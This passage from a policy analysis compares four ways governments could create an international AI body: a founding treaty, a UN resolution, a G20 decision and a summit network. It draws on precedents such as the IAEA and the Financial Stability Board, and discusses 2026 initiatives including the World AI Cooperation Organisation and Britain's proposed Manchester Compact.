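Moving a proposal from the UN to the G20 would not satisfy the United States, which raised the same objection at Chapel Hill. A narrower task has a better chance of American support. Helberg listed cyberattacks and deepfakes as possible subjects, and a drafter could begin with an agreement to share reports of cyberattacks by AI agents through the existing national institutes, with no new staff. This would disappoint supporters of a regulator, but it would test whether the American offer to coordinate is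 serious.

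## How an international body is created, and what exists so far

Governments could share incident reports through their existing institutes. Most larger proposals would need a new organisation, which governments can create in four main ways. They can sign a founding treaty, pass a resolution in the UN General Assembly, take a decision in a group such as the G20, or use a summit text to start an informal network.

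| Route | Precedent | Leaders propose or promise it | It can begin work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 8 December 1953 | 29 July 1957, when its statute took effect | 3 years and 7 months |
| UN resolution | UN scientific panel on AI | 22 September 2024 | February 2026, when it got its members | Nearly 17 months |
| G20 decision | Financial Stability Board | 15 November 2008 | June 2009, at its first meeting | 7 months |
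| Summit text | Network of AI safety institutes | 21 May 2024 | November 2024, at its first meeting | 6 months |

The faster routes are faster mainly because governments give up less, so the table is not a ranking.

### A founding treaty

To create an international body by treaty, states negotiate a text, sign it and ratify it at home. The body exists in law once enough of them have ratified. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in a speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the agency unless governments also promised not to use nuclear weapons. Eight states, all on friendly terms with Washington, began drafting without the Soviet Union, then brought it in along with India and two others. A conference of 81 states approved the agency's statute in October 1956.

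The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from a group of five countries (Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States). Any three of the five could have stopped the agency by staying out. A drafter of an AI treaty faces a similar choice. If the treaty requires ratification by both the United States and China, either can block it alone, but if it requires neither, the organisation may open with no authority over most frontier developers.

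The nuclear test ban treaty shows the risk of such a clause. It opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, and neither of those two has ratified it. Its signatories partly worked around this by setting up a preparatory commission, which runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. The signatories of an AI treaty could likewise set up a commission to start work on testing methods before the treaty took effect.

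States can make a treaty among themselves without the agreement of other states, but a country's parliament can keep it from joining even after its government has signed. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent. A treaty can impose any obligations its members are willing to accept, and it is the only one of the four routes that can create an international regulator by itself.

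Even a treaty may take a long time to establish inspections. The IAEA did not get its main inspection task until 1970, more than 16 years after Eisenhower's speech. The Council of Europe's convention on AI was quicker but created no inspectors. In 2019 a committee began studying whether a convention was feasible, and another, formed in 2022, negotiated the text, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, about five years after the work began. At that pace, any limit on computing power in a treaty's main text would be out of date before the treaty took effect, so negotiators would do better to put such numbers in an annex that members can revise by vote.

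### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China has taken the treaty route. Its government proposed a global AI organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Under the agreement, the World AI Cooperation Organisation will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports.

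The speed is less surprising given how little the agreement seems to ask of its members. It covers the organisation's purposes, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) describes three areas of work:

- The priority is helping countries build up their AI capacity, through training, joint research and technical cooperation, so that developing countries benefit equally.
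- The organisation will match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encourage open-source development.
- It will support the UN's role in AI governance and help carry out the Global Digital Compact.

Xinhua calls the organisation a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. Its account mentions no power to set binding rules, inspect a company or test a model. The organisation would therefore be an international AI body but not a regulator. But RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists promoting safe and ethical AI among the organisation's objectives.

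The founding signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

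The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, did not sign. None of the signatories named in these reports belongs to the EU. The conference that opened in Shanghai the day after the signing drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many governments came without joining. Still, the signatories extend beyond China's closest partners to include Brazil and Indonesia, which both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

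Xinhua's headline *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) is premature. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement only on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Yicai reports, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and that preparations for the organisation were continuing. With one known ratification out of 38, the agreement is almost certainly not in force.

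It is hard to judge how much the organisation will matter for frontier AI. Its priorities, access and training, match what many developing countries have asked for. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023. Under current plans, it would do little about a dangerous model. But the IAEA also began with a broad promise to spread the benefits of a technology, and became best known for inspections only later. If China's partners later wanted the organisation to run tests, it would already have a headquarters and a voting procedure, though developers in the United States would still be outside its reach.

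### A UN resolution

The second UN-wide option is a General Assembly resolution, which is much less demanding than a treaty. A member state submits a draft, the Assembly's president usually asks two ambassadors to lead consultations on it, and the members adopt it by consensus or by vote. No state has a veto. Most resolutions need a simple majority of those voting, and budget questions need two-thirds. Because a resolution does not normally bind states, the new body cannot give orders to a government or a company. A state that loses the vote can also refuse to help or to pay.

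Governments created the two UN bodies on AI through the General Assembly. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, leaders promised to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led consultations on the terms, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as government representatives. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. Their main task is to write a yearly report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and they are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Guterres picked the candidates from more than 2,600 applicants. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia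 and Ukraine abstaining.

The United States, the most powerful state in AI, objected to the appointments but could not stop them, because they were decided by vote. However, the panel has no right to see unreleased models, so it depends on what companies and institutes choose to publish, and most of the leading companies are American.

The panel presented its first assessment to the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. On 22 November it added a short brief on how countries can build capacity, according to allAfrica. The brief recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models work much worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Yoshua Bengio sits on the panel and leads the separate scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit. His double role may help keep the panel and the report from repeating each other, though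 it is still unclear why governments need both.

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and civil society compare experience and discuss cooperation. Every UN member can attend, and 170 countries did in Geneva. The Dialogue does not deal with military AI and cannot make binding decisions. The main record of the first session is a summary by its co-chairs, so no government can later be said to have agreed to any particular sentence in it.

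In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and the Costa Rican technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora complain that scientists and diplomats are working on separate tracks "with no structured way to talk to one another". They want the panel's evidence to have a formal channel into the Dialogue before its next session, in May 2027. They also want the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the G7 code of conduct and the commitments that companies made in Seoul, and a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to take part.

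These are modest requests, and the first would require almost nothing. The baseline is harder to agree on because most of the texts on their list are voluntary, and a government that accepted one as a guide for companies may not want it to become a UN standard.

### Guterres's request for a risk framework

At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. He wants it to include shared testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country put the measures into practice. Countries' capacity varies widely, with 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents in high-income countries and six in low-income countries, according to World Bank figures cited by Global Issues.

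Guterres's envoy had said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, which leaves a General Assembly resolution as the obvious route. Only member states can submit a draft resolution to the Assembly, so Guterres cannot do it himself, and no government seems to have done so yet.

His successor will have some support. At the Assembly's main week of speeches in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. The number of countries backing Norway and Finland's call for control of frontier models had risen from 21 to 32 by 20 November. That is well short of the 117 votes the scientific panel received, but any one of the 32 could propose a resolution.

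A year is a short time for negotiations at the UN. The Assembly took 11 months to turn a promise that leaders had already made into terms of reference for the panel, and almost six more to appoint its members. UN members could probably agree on a few pages of principles within a year, but common tests that officials could run would take longer. Arguments over the word "oversight" alone could take up much of the time, since some governments would read it as the first step towards a regulator.

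### A decision by the G20

A G20 body begins as a proposal, usually from the country holding the presidency. Ministers and sherpas work out the details, and leaders then adopt it by consensus, so any member can block it.

The Financial Stability Board shows how quickly an international body can be created. In Washington on 15 November 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, G20 leaders called for more emerging economies to join the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller group that the G7 had set up in 1999. In London on 2 April 2009, they agreed to replace the forum with the board, which first met that June. The board's charter creates no legal rights or duties, and the board became a legal entity only in 2013, as an association under Swiss law.

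Mark Carney's proposed technology stability board would probably follow the same path as the Financial Stability Board, but without several of its advantages. The financial board inherited a secretariat in Basel and the working habits of the Financial Stability Forum, whose members had already worked together for ten years. Leaders were frightened by a crisis they could all see, and the United States supported the board's creation. The closest AI equivalent to the forum is the network of national institutes, which China and India have not joined.

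As Stan points out, the G20 cannot compel anyone or create a regulator, though governments often refer to its wording when they act domestically. A consensus among its members can also be less significant than it sounds. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick calling the agreement at Chapel Hill "no small feat", but the ministers had left frontier models out of the agreement.

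### The British plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the Miami summit in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use it to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). *2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, cites The Economist in reporting that the leaders' summit will be in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. That is four days after the end of the one-year period Guterres set for his framework. British officials could use the UN text if it exists by then, but they may instead find that every government has held back its concessions until the Manchester summit.

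On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the hoped-for agreement the Manchester Compact and set out four "guardrails":

- People keep control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

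Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee that day. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to a transcript published by one of the committee's members (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also credited the word "guardrails" to President Trump, which looks like an attempt to borrow language that Washington would find hard to reject, much as negotiators reuse agreed language.

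The plan is still at an early stage. Burnham called the four points "the start of a conversation", and there is no public draft. The announcement does not mention a new organisation, so the Compact could be just another declaration. Britain's AI Security Institute has promised standards before Miami, which would give other governments their first specific text to respond to.

Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both the United States and China on board, and Burnham has admitted that a system acceptable to both will not be easy. Each country has reason to dislike one of the guardrails. Placing independent experts inside American laboratories would raise the strongest form of the security objection to foreign inspectors. China may find the last guardrail harder, because several of its leading companies publish their models' weights, and a developer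 who does that cannot keep them from bad actors. The Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai also plans to encourage open-source AI. British drafters could limit the guardrail to models above a certain level of danger, but they would need to secure agreement on that level.

Britain wants an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), but some members of parliament want stronger oversight sooner. Waiting makes some sense, because a national law might clash with whatever the G20 agrees. But Britain would then be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own institute has no legal right to carry out. A British law giving the institute that right would make the request more credible.

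Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists internal disagreements and a very tight timetable as further obstacles. The "coalition of the willing" in its title would be the natural fallback. If one G20 member blocked the Compact, Britain could publish it in Manchester as a separate text for those who wanted to sign, with roughly the standing of France's Paris Call.

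### A summit text that starts a network

The easiest way to create an international body requires only a sentence in a declaration or an annex. Leaders announce that their institutes will cooperate, officials agree on what to work on, and the institutes meet. The network of AI safety institutes began this way at the Seoul summit. A government that refuses to join cannot stop the others, and no parliament has to approve the arrangement.

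A network of this kind cannot bind its members, and its stability depends on their governments' continued interest. Each institute takes instructions from its own ministers, who can change its task or cut its budget without consulting other countries. The American centre has already changed its name twice and stopped publishing its evaluations.

But informal groups can grow. The Financial Stability Forum was informal, and ten years after it was founded, G20 leaders who needed to act quickly built on it. A network that has agreed on test methods and learned to handle secrets would be useful to the founders of a stronger body, even if its members never intended to create one.

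### Wording the clause that starts each route

In each row of the table, the invented clauses run from a promise to think about a body to a decision to create it.

| Route | Consider | Prepare | Establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | "We will consider whether frontier AI requires a treaty." | "We will open negotiations on a treaty by 1 March 2028." | "The Parties hereby establish the Agency." |
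| UN resolution | "*Invites* Member States to consider a risk management framework." | "*Requests* the Secretary-General to submit draft terms of reference by 1 June 2027." | "*Decides* to establish a panel of 30 experts, which will report every year." |
| G20 decision | "Our ministers will consider the case for a technology stability board." | "Our ministers will bring a draft charter to our next summit." | "We decide to establish the board, which will meet by June." |
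| Summit text | "We will consider closer cooperation between our institutes." | "Our institutes will meet by November to plan joint tests." | "We establish a network of our institutes, with Kenya as its first chair." |

The strongest verb works only if the signatories have the power to do what it describes. A summit of 30 countries cannot establish a UN panel, but it can write "We will propose a resolution to establish a panel at the next session of the General Assembly". This wording is weaker, but it gives each signatory something to do. Leaders at a summit also cannot establish a treaty organisation. They can promise to negotiate the treaty, which is where the word "establish" belongs, as in the IAEA's statute.

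The September call by Norway and Finland asks UN members to "explore" creating an institution, which belongs in the first column. To move it into the second without losing many of its 32 countries, a drafter could keep the wording soft but say who should act and by when: "We ask Norway and Finland to present options for an institution, with their costs, by May 2027." Signing this would not commit a country to an institution. But officials would have to work out what one would do and who would pay for it, and governments could then debate an actual plan.

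Besides its verb, a clause in the last column should specify who the first members are, who provides staff until the body has its own, where the money comes from and when the first meeting takes place. If negotiators cannot agree on these points, they are not ready to write "decide to establish", and setting a deadline for a draft charter will probably achieve more.
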